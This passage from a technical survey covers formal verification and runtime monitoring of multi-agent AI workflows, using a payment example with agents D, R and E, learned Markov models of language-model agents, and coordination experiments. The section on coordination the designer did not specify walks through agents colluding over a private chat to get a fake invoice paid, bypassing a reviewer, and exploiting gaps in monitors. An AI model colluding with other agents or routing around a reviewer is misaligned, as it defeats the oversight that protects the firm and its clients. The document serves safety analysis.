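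Because the strategies are non-uniform, a "can" verdict may depend on the pilot responding to differences that aren't visible from the cockpit.

The experiments' action lists include only two of the eleven accelerations for each pilot in each state. The protocol treats the accelerations an advisory permits as the only ones the pilot can choose, though a real pilot might ignore the advisory. To prove that our pilot can avoid a collision, the designer has to give the *other* pilot every acceleration that might occur, and to prove that our pilot can't, the designer has to do the same for our pilot. If our pilot's list leaves out accelerations that a bad advisory forbids, the model could show a false responsibility void when the pilot could have disobeyed the advisory.

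### Agents with memory

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that consist entirely of a ReLU network. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers systems with any number of neural-symbolic agents.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) handles recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one step to the next as memory. It checks properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens on every run and cannot refer to coalitions. The agents follow their trained policies, and only the environment's behaviour, such as the wind, is left open.

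The method starts with bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network one layer and one time step at a time. This is fast but loses information, as the paper's small example shows. Its network has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0. At each step it computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and then replaces z with ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). Since y₁ is never larger than y₂, z is always 0. But bound propagation treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, although both depend on the same inputs. It uses only the facts that y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, so its upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The bounds for the robot's middle cell have the same flaw, since they allow both scores to be 0.2 at once.

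An integer program keeps track of such links but takes much longer to solve. The paper combines the two methods. For example, the bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU in y₂ leaves it unchanged and the solver needs no yes/no variable for that ReLU.

This was tested on a simulated lunar lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The question was whether the lander's tilt stays below π/30 (6 degrees) at a given step.

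| Step | Unrolling the network (2019 method) | Integer program alone (2023 method) | Bounds, then integer program (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 s | 5.8 s | Under 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 77.7 s | 50.4 s |
| 10 | Over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The paper claims a speed-up of around an order of magnitude over the integer program alone at the later steps, but its figures for step 10 show a speed-up of only 3.5 to 4 times, depending on the tilt limit. The speed-up over the 2019 method is about 170 times by step 5. In a separate test with two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

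Some of the proofs cover unlimited time. The general problem is undecidable, so the method can fail to give an answer, but it sometimes finds an *invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If no state in the set is harmful, the harm never happens. The method used an invariant to prove that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units always keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The proof covers a simplified cart, with straight pieces replacing the curves in its equations of motion. To get a verdict on the real cart, a designer would need to add the approximation error to the model as extra possible outcomes.

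LTL can't express "this coalition can prevent the harm", but such a tool could help prove it. A trained policy is a uniform strategy, because the same observations and memory always produce the same action. So the designer could keep the networks of the coalition's members and replace every other agent with an environment that may take any action in that agent's upper bound. If the tool then proves that no run reaches the harm, the coalition can preclude the harm by acting as trained. This use of the tool is an inference and does not appear in the paper. If the proof fails, the coalition might still have another strategy that precludes the harm, unless the designer has adopted the policy reading.

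### Games with chance

The networks in neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games also handle perception, but the agents' private states can change at random. In the zero-sum version by Yan and colleagues, two cars compete for two parking spots in a square. A network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units assigns each car to one of 16 grid points. A car can park only if the network places it at a parking spot, so a perception error can remove parking from the car's available actions.

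The example would need changes before it could serve as a responsibility check. Two cars count as having crashed if the network assigns them to the same grid point. This suits the algorithm, because all states in a region then get the same label, but two cars that touch while assigned to different grid points would not count as having crashed. The harm label should come from the cars' real positions.

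The algorithm approximates the expected total reward that one side can guarantee, with each step's reward worth 0.6 times that of the step before. The penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, but a crash ten steps ahead counts for only about 6, so a strategy could score well and still lead to a crash. The probability of avoiding harm would be a better measure. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a model checker that can analyse such probabilities for finite games.

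Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, return to the two aircraft and add a score for how much each pilot trusts the advisories. For a fixed starting state and a limited number of steps, only finitely many states are reachable. The program can run the networks on each of those states and build the whole game tree without using cells. But the result covers only that starting state and may not hold for nearby ones. The delivery robot, for example, crosses safely from x = 0.2 but collides from x = 0.21.

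The tree also grows quickly. Solving all of it scales poorly, so Yan and colleagues offer an approximation. They look for equilibria, in which no pilot gains by being the only one to change plans. Preclusion, unlike an equilibrium, can't rely on the other pilot's interest in avoiding a crash.

Both papers assume that agents can base decisions on the full state, including differences that their networks don't detect. A proof that a coalition can prevent harm could therefore rely on information its members don't have. Yan and colleagues say that no general algorithms exist for the version with limited observation.

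### What blocks the step to language models

None of these experiments involves a language model. The methods' assumptions suggest why it would be hard to apply them to R, the reviewer in the payment workflow.

Size is the obvious obstacle to deriving a finite model from a language model's weights. Each aircraft network has about 13,000 weights and biases, while Qwen3.5-27B, the open-weight model from the experiment on test awareness, has about 27 billion, two million times as many. Bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, and a language model runs all its layers again for every token it writes. Most language models also multiply some internal values by each other, so their outputs are not piecewise linear and the exact translation does not work. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* says that its formulation could cover other designs, including the state-space model Mamba, but its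 experiments use only small recurrent networks.

Text is also hard to divide into cells. A gap can take any value between 0.4 and 0.6, but no invoice is halfway between a real one and a fake one. A program could put bounds around the numbers that represent the words, but most points within those bounds would correspond to no text. Listing every input is infeasible too, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

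R's environment is also harder to model. The aircraft follow equations of motion that fit on two lines, but nobody has equations for R's environment, which includes clients, a bank and anyone who can send an invoice. The designer can assume that they might do anything, which is safe, but then very few coalitions can guarantee much.

If the software draws tokens at random, the weights alone do not rule out any action, so the designer would need to bound the probability of each action instead.

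Finally, many of the strongest models are available only as an online service. Their customers don't have the weights, so only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's permission, could attempt this kind of analysis.

A designer can avoid most of these obstacles by restricting what R reads. Suppose R never sees the invoice, only a form with two yes/no fields (is there a matching order, and is the bank account known?), one of 10 price bands and one of 200 payees. That makes 8,000 possible inputs. If the software always takes the most likely token and R has no memory of earlier requests, the designer can run all 8,000 and get a complete table of what R does, without access to the weights. Another program must then fill in the form correctly, and the game model must include that program too. If the form has a free-text field, the table is no longer complete, and the designer must again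 learn from a sample of R's behaviour.

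## Learning a finite model from recorded runs

If the reviewer R reads free text, the designer can't run it on every possible input. But the designer can record what R does and derive a finite model from the recordings. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent many times and save each run as a sequence of actions and observations.
2. Translate every step into a small vocabulary. For example, "looked up order 4471" and "searched the ledger for Acme" both become *check*.
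3. Merge the points in the runs from which the agent continues in similar ways. These become the states of the model.
4. Count how often each state leads to each other state, and use the shares as probabilities.

Learning a finite model from recorded runs usually produces a Markov chain, and several groups have built such chains for language-model agents since 2025. The chains help predict what an agent will do, but checking responsibility also requires knowing what the agent could have done instead.

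### Merging states in a small example

Suppose R can look up records before it decides. The designer gives it 100 fake invoices and translates each run into the words *check*, *approve* and *reject*. R checks one to three times in every run.

| Point in the run | Visits | R approves next | R rejects next | R checks again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After the second check | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
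| After the third check | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, is a standard algorithm for the merging step. It first arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a branch until they differ. Here the tree has ten nodes: the start, three checks, and an approval and a rejection after each check.

The algorithm then looks for nodes that it can merge. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, set three conditions for this in their extension of Alergia:

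- Both nodes have the same label, such as *check*.
- Each possible next step is about equally frequent after both nodes.
- The nodes that follow them meet the same conditions.

The test for "about equally" is looser when there is less data. In the usual form of the test, the frequencies after two nodes with n₁ and n₂ visits may differ by up to √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂). The designer chooses ε, and a smaller ε raises this limit, so the algorithm merges more nodes. With ε = 0.05, the limit for the first and second checks is 44 percentage points. Their frequencies are identical (60%, 20% and 20%), so the algorithm merges them. It also merges the third check, because its frequencies differ from those of the second by at most 20 points and the limit for 20 and 4 visits is 98 points.

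The four remaining states are start, check, approve and reject. Of 124 visits to *check*, 75 lead to approval, 25 to rejection and 24 to another check. The model now has a loop, so it allows ten checks in a row, which R never did.

If R had rejected all 20 invoices right after the second check, the approval rates of 60% and 0% would have been too far apart for Alergia to merge the two *check* states. The model would then have kept both, which is how Alergia can detect that an agent's history affects what it does next.

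But with little data, the algorithm merges almost any two nodes. Suppose R gives up after a third check and approves the invoice. All four runs with a third check end in approval, but the difference is still within the limit, so the merged model shows R approving about 61% of the time. Mao and colleagues treat two nodes as compatible unless there is evidence that they differ. This is a poor default for a safety check, because dangerous states are often rare.

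The designer can use domain knowledge to forbid particular merges. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes a software library for these algorithms, does this for a car alarm, where the sequence of actions reveals whether the car is locked. In the payment workflow, the designer could forbid merging a state where the money has left the account with one where it hasn't.

### Three models of real agents

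In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) applied Alergia to a language-model agent that tests computer security. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 test machines, with at most 20 turns per run. A language model proposed categories for the actions and observations, merged those that meant the same thing, and assigned each step to a category. This saves a lot of manual work, but any labeling errors the model makes carry over into the chain.

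The chains can be large for so little data. One machine's chain has 57 states, and 20 runs of 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven visits per state on average. The authors present the work as a proof of concept. They leave formal verification of the chains for later and warn that long runs and changing tasks may cause problems.

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang and Wei (2025) chose the vocabulary by hand. Each state is a combination of yes/no statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". They learned a Markov chain for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 runs per task. While the agent works, a monitor uses the chain to compute the probability that it will stay safe, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

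Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the probability fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also cut completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent in its prompt instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but raised one in 75% of safe runs at 0.5.

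In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned finite models from twelve public datasets of agent runs, including software repair, web browsing and customer service. Fixed rules turn each message into a word, usually the name of the tool the agent called. The method then merges all points in the runs where the most recent word is the same. The resulting models have one state per word plus a start state, or 7 to 43 states in total. Alergia needed up to six times as many states.

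The model is small because the method ignores earlier history. In the version of the example where R always rejects after a second check, the method still produces a single *check* state. The model therefore includes a run in which R checks twice and then approves, though R never did this.

Even so, the models replayed at least 99.7% of steps in runs that Cho and colleagues had held back for testing. This is little evidence of safety, because whether a model can replay a run predicts failure no better than chance. Features based on how surprising each step is predict failure much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On a dataset where 84% of runs fail, the live monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, which is lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run.

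Two limitations of this method would matter in a responsibility check. It drops any transition that occurred only once, unless the state has no other continuation. If D split a payment once in a thousand runs, the model would leave out that route around the reviewer. Also, when the researchers deleted one step from real runs, the models still accepted 2% to 39% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. A model could therefore accept a payment that skipped review.

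Cho and colleagues also conclude that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of steps more than the language model does. The better evidence for this is that the models built separately for each of four language models have nearly the same states and share a core of 80–92% of transitions. Cho and colleagues also report that a single model built from all four sets of runs replays them perfectly, but this was bound to happen because the merging method keeps nearly every recorded transition. If the similarity between the separate models holds more widely, it supports basing an agent's upper bound on its tools.

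| | Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Wang and Wei | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20 runs on each of 12 machines | 30 runs per task or driving scenario | Twelve public datasets |
| Vocabulary | A language model chooses it | Experts choose yes/no statements | Rules for each dataset extract it |
| Which points become one state | Those with similar futures | Those with the same yes/no answers | Those with the same last step |
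| Main limit | Few visits per state | The chosen statements must capture all relevant history | The model covers only observed behaviour |

### How many visits a probability needs

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After n independent visits to a state, the chance that the error is at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep the error below 0.05 with 99% confidence, we solve 2e^(−2n × 0.05²) = 0.01 for n, which gives about 1,060 visits.

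Wang and Wei illustrate their method with a chain in which the household agent turns the stove on in 31 of 184 visits to a state. The estimated probability is 16.85%, give or take 12 points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%.

| Visits to a state | Margin of error at 99% confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62 points | The average for the 57-state chain, at most |
| 20 | 36 points | A state that each of 20 runs visits once |
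| 184 | 12 points | The stove example |
| 1,060 | 5 points | |
| 26,500 | 1 point | |

These figures count visits to a state, not runs, so if only one run in 50 reaches the state, 1,060 visits take about 53,000 runs. A model also contains many probabilities, and the designer usually wants all of them to be accurate at once. To estimate 30 probabilities within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence that all 30 are that accurate, each state needs about 1,740 visits.

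Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true probability, so the upper limit it gives is higher than necessary for events that never occur in testing. If R never approves a fake invoice in 1,060 visits, the formula used earlier for clean test records gives a 99% upper limit of 0.43%, compared with 5% from Hoeffding's inequality.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities for each step can also lead to a large error in the predicted chance of harm. Suppose that in some state, each step has a 0.1% chance of harm and a 0.1% chance of a safe finish, and otherwise the run stays in that state. Half of the runs that reach this state then end in harm. If the designer estimates the chance of harm per step at 0.3%, the estimate is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model predicts harm in 75% of those runs.

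Wang and Wei therefore use a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, which applies to the final answer. "Approximately" refers to the permitted error and "probably" to the confidence level. For an error of 10 points at 95% confidence, the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 runs under the strongest version of the guarantee. The driving scenarios require 185 to 1,016 runs under a weaker version that covers only the property being monitored. Wang and Wei used 30 runs for each and acknowledge that this doesn't certify the models. Their results show that a rough chain can be useful for warnings, but a proof needs a more accurate one.

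For a responsibility check, which transitions exist may matter more than their exact probabilities. Cho and colleagues bound the number of runs needed to observe every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then (1/p) × ln(r/δ) independent runs will include all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 51 transitions that each appear in at least 1% of runs, about 693 runs are enough at 95% confidence. If the rarest appears in one run in a thousand, ten times as many runs are needed.

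### What more runs can't fix

None of these formulas covers a state that never appears in the recordings. Wang and Wei partly address this by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that their domain rules permit. If a state was visited 184 times and has three permitted transitions, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. This number comes from the add-one rule, not from evidence, and the method adds no states beyond those in the recorded runs.

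A poor vocabulary is harder to detect. Suppose D splits payments for 1% of new requests but 40% of requests that R has already rejected once. If the vocabulary has only one word for both kinds of request, and 900 of 1,000 requests are new, the designer sees 49 splits and estimates a rate of 4.9%. More runs make this estimate more precise, but it is still wrong for both kinds. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

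The recordings also apply only to the conditions in which the designer made them. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, avoid sampling by building a Markov chain from a language model's token probabilities, starting each chain from one fixed prompt. They found that replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym could change the results significantly, so even a chain with no sampling error may not apply to a slightly different prompt.

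Their method also has to leave out some text. It follows only the most likely tokens at each step and puts the rest into an "other" state. If the tokens it follows cover 90% of the probability at each step, the chain covers only 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the probability after ten tokens. The designer would have to assume that the remaining 65% might contain the harm.

### Why a Markov chain is not a game model

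Even a perfect Markov chain would not be enough for a responsibility check. Suppose R approves 1,000 out of 1,000 fake invoices. R might have a working reject command that it never uses, or it might have no reject command at all. In both versions of the system, D can't hold or split a request, and E can't stop a payment. On the interface reading of ability, there is a responsibility void among single agents if the command is missing, but not if R has it, because R could then have rejected the invoices.

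Both versions produce the same recordings and therefore the same chain, so no algorithm can give the right verdict for both from the recordings alone, no matter how many runs it has or how well it merges states. On the policy reading, the two versions count as the same, but then R escapes responsibility by always approving.

The missing information is easiest to see in a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP lists the actions available in each state and gives each action its own probabilities for the next state. As Gross (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, notes, fixing the agent's policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The chain's probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

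P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. Checking responsibility requires knowing what follows from each action, including those with π(a | s) = 0, but the chain contains only the sum over actions.

The sum can also hide which agent did what. The money leaves in 72% of cases if R approves 90% of fake invoices and E pays 80% of those, and also if R approves 80% and E pays 90%. A chain that records only whether the money left is the same in both cases.

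*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a known MDP. A program queries a language model for its action in each state it reaches, builds the resulting Markov chain and checks it. The designer can still use the original MDP to find out what another action would have done. A designer who learns the chain from recordings has no such MDP to use.

The recordings are still useful evidence for the bounds on each agent's actions, and a recorded run that ends in harm proves that the harm is reachable. The designer should use the original run as proof, because merging states can create runs that never happened.

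### Getting the choices from interventions

The designer can find out what an unused action would do by taking it in the agent's place. A script could send the reject command through R's interface and record whether the money stays in the account. Repeating this for every action and state supplies the missing transitions. These tests don't show that R itself would ever reject an invoice. To investigate that, the designer must separately let R choose its own actions and change what it reads.

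Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran an experiment of this second kind, although their aim was to improve performance. They used the chains learned from the larger model to give hints to two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each smaller model made five attempts on each of the 12 machines.

| Hints | Successes by the 8-billion model (of 60) | Successes by the 14-billion model (of 60) |
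|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
| A short strategy | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide | 5 | 13 |
| One suggested step at a time | 17 | 23 |

The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on one machine without hints and on six with step-by-step hints. A designer who set its upper bound from the unaided runs would have left out much of what it can do. The warnings in Wang and Wei's household tests are a similar intervention, since they changed how often the agent behaved unsafely.

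### Models with explicit inputs

IoAlergia, the extension of Alergia by Mao and colleagues, learns an MDP from runs in which inputs and outputs alternate. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes how it builds a tree, merges nodes with similar futures and turns any node that matches no other into a new state. Unlike Alergia, IoAlergia compares the frequencies separately for each input.

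The tester must keep trying every input in every state, including those that may be unavailable. If an input is unavailable, the system returns an error and stays in the same state. IoAlergia uses these errors to separate states with different available inputs, so the learned model records which inputs are available in each state, which a Markov chain does not.

The choices in the learned model depend on which part of the system receives the inputs. If the designer sends invoices to R and records its answers, the inputs are the clients' choices, and R's choices still appear only as probabilities. To model R's options, the designer has to treat R's commands as the inputs and everything around R as the system. A script then sends the commands, so the data include commands that R never uses.

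A model checker can use the MDP to compute the highest and lowest probability of harm over all ways of choosing the inputs. This treats all the inputs as the choices of a single player. To check a coalition, the designer must also record which agent controls each input and use a tool for games, such as PRISM-games. If three agents with two actions each move at the same time, each state has eight joint actions, so 1,060 visits per joint action means 8,480 visits per state.

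IoAlergia also assumes that the current state, the input and the next output determine the next state. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes that for other systems, IoAlergia can learn only an approximation, which often has more states. Even on a small grid world that fits the assumption, the learned model couldn't generate some of the observations used in the comparison, and such gaps could invalidate a no-void proof.

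### Intervals for uncertain probabilities

Robust Markov learning replaces each probability with an interval. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, start with very wide intervals and narrow them as data come in, so rarely visited states keep wide intervals. Their monitor then reports the highest risk under any Markov chain whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

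In a test with two robots, an ordinary learned chain underestimated the risk of a collision in almost half the runs, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. But the method requires the states and possible transitions to be known in advance. With some variables left out of a model of snakes and ladders, even the interval version underestimated some risks.

The intervals can also be too narrow to use in a proof. If the designer starts with an interval from 1% to 99% and gives it the weight of ten observations, the stove example's 31 out of 184 narrows it to about 16% to 21%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 5% to 29% for the same data. Skurka and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the true values with unlimited data, but this doesn't guarantee that a given interval contains the true value. A designer who needs a stated confidence level can use the Hoeffding intervals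 instead.

Adding intervals to a chain doesn't make it a game either. The checker finds the highest risk by using the worst value in each interval, but no agent chooses that value. The proof model should therefore resolve the choice against the coalition, like the uncertain action in the delivery robot's middle cell.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents that use tools. It computes an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation without assuming that errors are independent. For example, two filters that each miss 5% of leaks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but could miss up to 5% if they fail on the same cases. Not assuming independence is a sensible precaution when two agents in a workflow share the same language model.

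Researchers have tried two of these ways to go beyond a plain Markov chain, prompt changes and robust probability limits, on language-model agents. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also cite TriCEGAR, which builds states from agents' logs for MDP-based monitoring, but they mention IoAlergia only as a possible extension of their method. Mao and colleagues tested IoAlergia on slot machines, and Skurka and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated aircraft, robots and a board game. None of these experiments produced a game model with separate choices for several language-model agents.

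## Coordination that the designer did not specify

There are two ways a game model can be wrong about how agents work together. Agents may cooperate to cause harm through a channel the model omits, such as a shared folder. They may also fail to cooperate to prevent harm, even though they can in the model. The second error is easy to overlook because it can happen when every agent is trying to help.

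### What a secret agreement changes

Suppose R is again a simple program that can certainly reject a request, and the designer has blocked split payments. The check proves that R can preclude the wrong payment. D and E then open a private chat and agree to get a fake invoice paid. The proof still holds, because R's strategy has to work against every combination of moves that D and E could make, whether or not they planned it together.

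R could even join the plot by approving the invoice as a favour to D. The money would then leave, but R could have rejected the invoice, so R is responsible and there is no void.

A new channel can invalidate the proof if it gives the agents a new action. If E also accepts approvals that D sends through the chat, D can bypass R, and R can no longer prevent the payment.

Giving outsiders new information is usually harmless, since ATL already lets them make every lucky guess. But it matters if the safeguard relies on chance. If R has time to check only half of all requests, chosen at random, a single fake has a 50% chance of getting past R. If D finds out which requests R will check, that chance rises to 100%. Messages to R are also a problem if R is a language model, because the designer may have tested R only on invoices without a note from D.

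Claims that a group *cannot* bring about a harm are more fragile. Suppose E can send a payment to one of two accounts, and one of them belongs to a thief. D knows which, but E doesn't. Without a channel, D and E have no strategy that guarantees that the thief gets the money. With one, D names the account and E pays it, so a single yes/no message reverses the verdict. (Even without the channel, E would pick the thief's account half the time if it guessed. "Cannot guarantee the harm" is a weak form of safety.)

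Claims that a group is minimal have the same weakness, since they are true only if no smaller group would have been enough. Suppose E needs D's knowledge to sort right payments from wrong ones, and only R can pass it on. The minimal group is then D, R and E. But if D can message E directly, D and E are enough.

| Claim | The agents only agree on a plan | They also share information | They gain an action |
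|---|---|---|---|
| R can preclude the harm | Still true | Still true, unless R relies on chance or the messages affect R | May be false |
| D and E cannot bring about the harm | Still true | May be false | May be false |
| D, R and E are a minimal group | Still true | May be false | May be false |

### Two agents and two backups

The other error is to assume that agents will manage to cooperate when they won't. Suppose the payment system has crashed. Agent A restores the ledger and agent B restores the list of payees, each from either Monday's backup or Tuesday's. They choose at the same moment and can't communicate. If they choose different days, the records don't match and money goes to the wrong accounts.

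In ATL, the pair can prevent the harm, because "both use Monday" and "both use Tuesday" are both uniform strategies that work. The pair also has this ability under the stricter readings, because A and B both know exactly what state the system is in, although neither knows what the other is about to choose.

If A picks Monday with probability p and B does so with probability q, independently, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If each picks Monday half the time, they match half the time. If each picks Monday 90% of the time, they match 82% of the time. If A picks Monday 90% of the time and B picks Tuesday 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time. If they favor the same day equally strongly, each would have to pick it about 99.5% of the time for them to match 99% of the time.

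When A and B fail to match, neither could have guaranteed a match alone, so no single agent is responsible under the check (a responsibility void). If the check also covers pairs, A and B are jointly responsible, though neither was careless. I would look first at whoever failed to give them a rule for coordinating.

People often solve such problems with *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. It measures success with the *coordination index*, the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. If mⱼ of n players pick option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). If seven of ten agents pick Monday and three pick Tuesday, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or about 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected if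 each agent chose by tossing a coin.

The main comparison used seven open-weight models and 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above.

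More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. If both backups always chose the first option, and A's prompt listed Monday first while B's listed Tuesday first, they would never choose the same day.

Models from the same family matched more often, so using copies of one model for A and B may help. A simpler remedy is to write "use the older backup" into both prompts and test whether each agent obeys. The designer should then check whether this particular plan prevents the harm, not just whether some plan does, as in standard ATL.

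### Logics in which a coalition can talk

Some logics assume that coalition members communicate. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) defines a version of ATL in which a coalition acts on its *distributed knowledge*, which is everything that follows from its members' combined knowledge. A strategy takes the combined history of the members' observations and returns an action for each member. The paper describes this as a virtual supervisor that collects the observations and tells each member what to do, but passes on no other information.

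A and B have no such supervisor, so using this logic to claim that they could have prevented the harm would repeat the mistake. The logic would be appropriate if the system had a real coordinator that could reach both agents in time.

The logic is more useful for proving that a group *cannot* do something. Any plan that agents can follow without talking is also available to a group that pools its knowledge. So if D and E can't guarantee the harm even with a supervisor, they can't do so without one on the subjective reading. A private chat that only carries information won't change that, but a channel that adds an action would invalidate the result. The check is also decidable for agents that remember everything, while the usual version of the problem is undecidable for such agents. It needs a larger model, because the algorithm has to track which sets of states the coalition considers possible.

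### Coordination without messages

Agents may influence each other even when they cannot send each other messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group does better when its agents settle into different roles.

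Riedl looked for *synergy*, meaning information that several agents' actions provide together but not separately. If the two backups, A and B, each choose by tossing their own fair coin, A's choice alone doesn't show whether they match, but the two choices together do. This kind of synergy isn't evidence of coordination, since it appears even when the agents choose independently. Riedl therefore measured how well the agents' guesses in one round predicted what happened in the next, and compared the results with shuffled data.

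Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, one gave each agent a persona, and one added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy was above the baseline in all three. But in the first two, the combined guesses of three agents carried almost no information about the group's next error. With the added instruction, the combined guesses did carry such information, and the agents took on more distinct roles. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

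The evidence for synergy depends on pooling many groups. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Riedl also used a single task, though four other models gave broadly similar results, apart from a small one that mostly failed to stop the swings. One reasoning model sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to work out what the other agents would do.

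*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this experiment to argue that researchers should make such measurements before calling a group's behaviour emergent. For designers, the experiment also shows that a shared score can link agents' behaviour, and that a small change to the prompt can alter the link. A test under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents will coordinate under another.

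### Two reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the firm adds a second reviewer, and a payment now needs approval from both. Each reviewer misses 10% of fake invoices. As with the two filters for leaks, the share of fake invoices that gets past both depends on whether they miss the same ones. If their errors have correlation ρ, that share is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| How the errors are related | Fakes that both miss, out of 1,000 |
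|---|---|
| They never miss the same invoice | 0 |
| Independent | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 55 |
| They always miss the same invoices | 100 |

If the two reviewers are copies of one model with the same prompt, and the software always takes the most likely token, they give the same answers and the second adds nothing. Drawing tokens at random doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose 20% of fakes are hard to spot, and each copy misses a random half of those but catches all the others. Each copy then misses 10% of all fakes, and both miss the same 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

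Identical agents sometimes cause less harm than independent ones. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of genuine invoices, and one rejection is enough to block a payment, two identical reviewers block 10% of genuine invoices. Two independent reviewers block 19%, and two that never reject the same genuine invoice block 20%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this approach *distributionally robust* verification. It starts from the probability of each error, or known limits on that probability, and finds the combination of errors that makes the harm most likely. The example with two reviewers has four unknowns: the probabilities that both miss a fake, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. These must add up to 1, and for each reviewer, the probabilities of the two cases in which that reviewer misses the fake must add up to 0.1. Under these constraints, the probability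 that both miss it can be at most 0.1.

Their example is an agent that removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A contains private data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, where the tool fails only when file A contains private data and file B does not, the chance is 30%. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the transfer if it used the worst-case figure but allow it if it assumed independence.

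The exact method needs a variable for every combination of facts, so 30 yes/no facts require more than a billion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. If the input probabilities are right, the answer may be too high but never too low, because every real distribution satisfies the resulting constraints.

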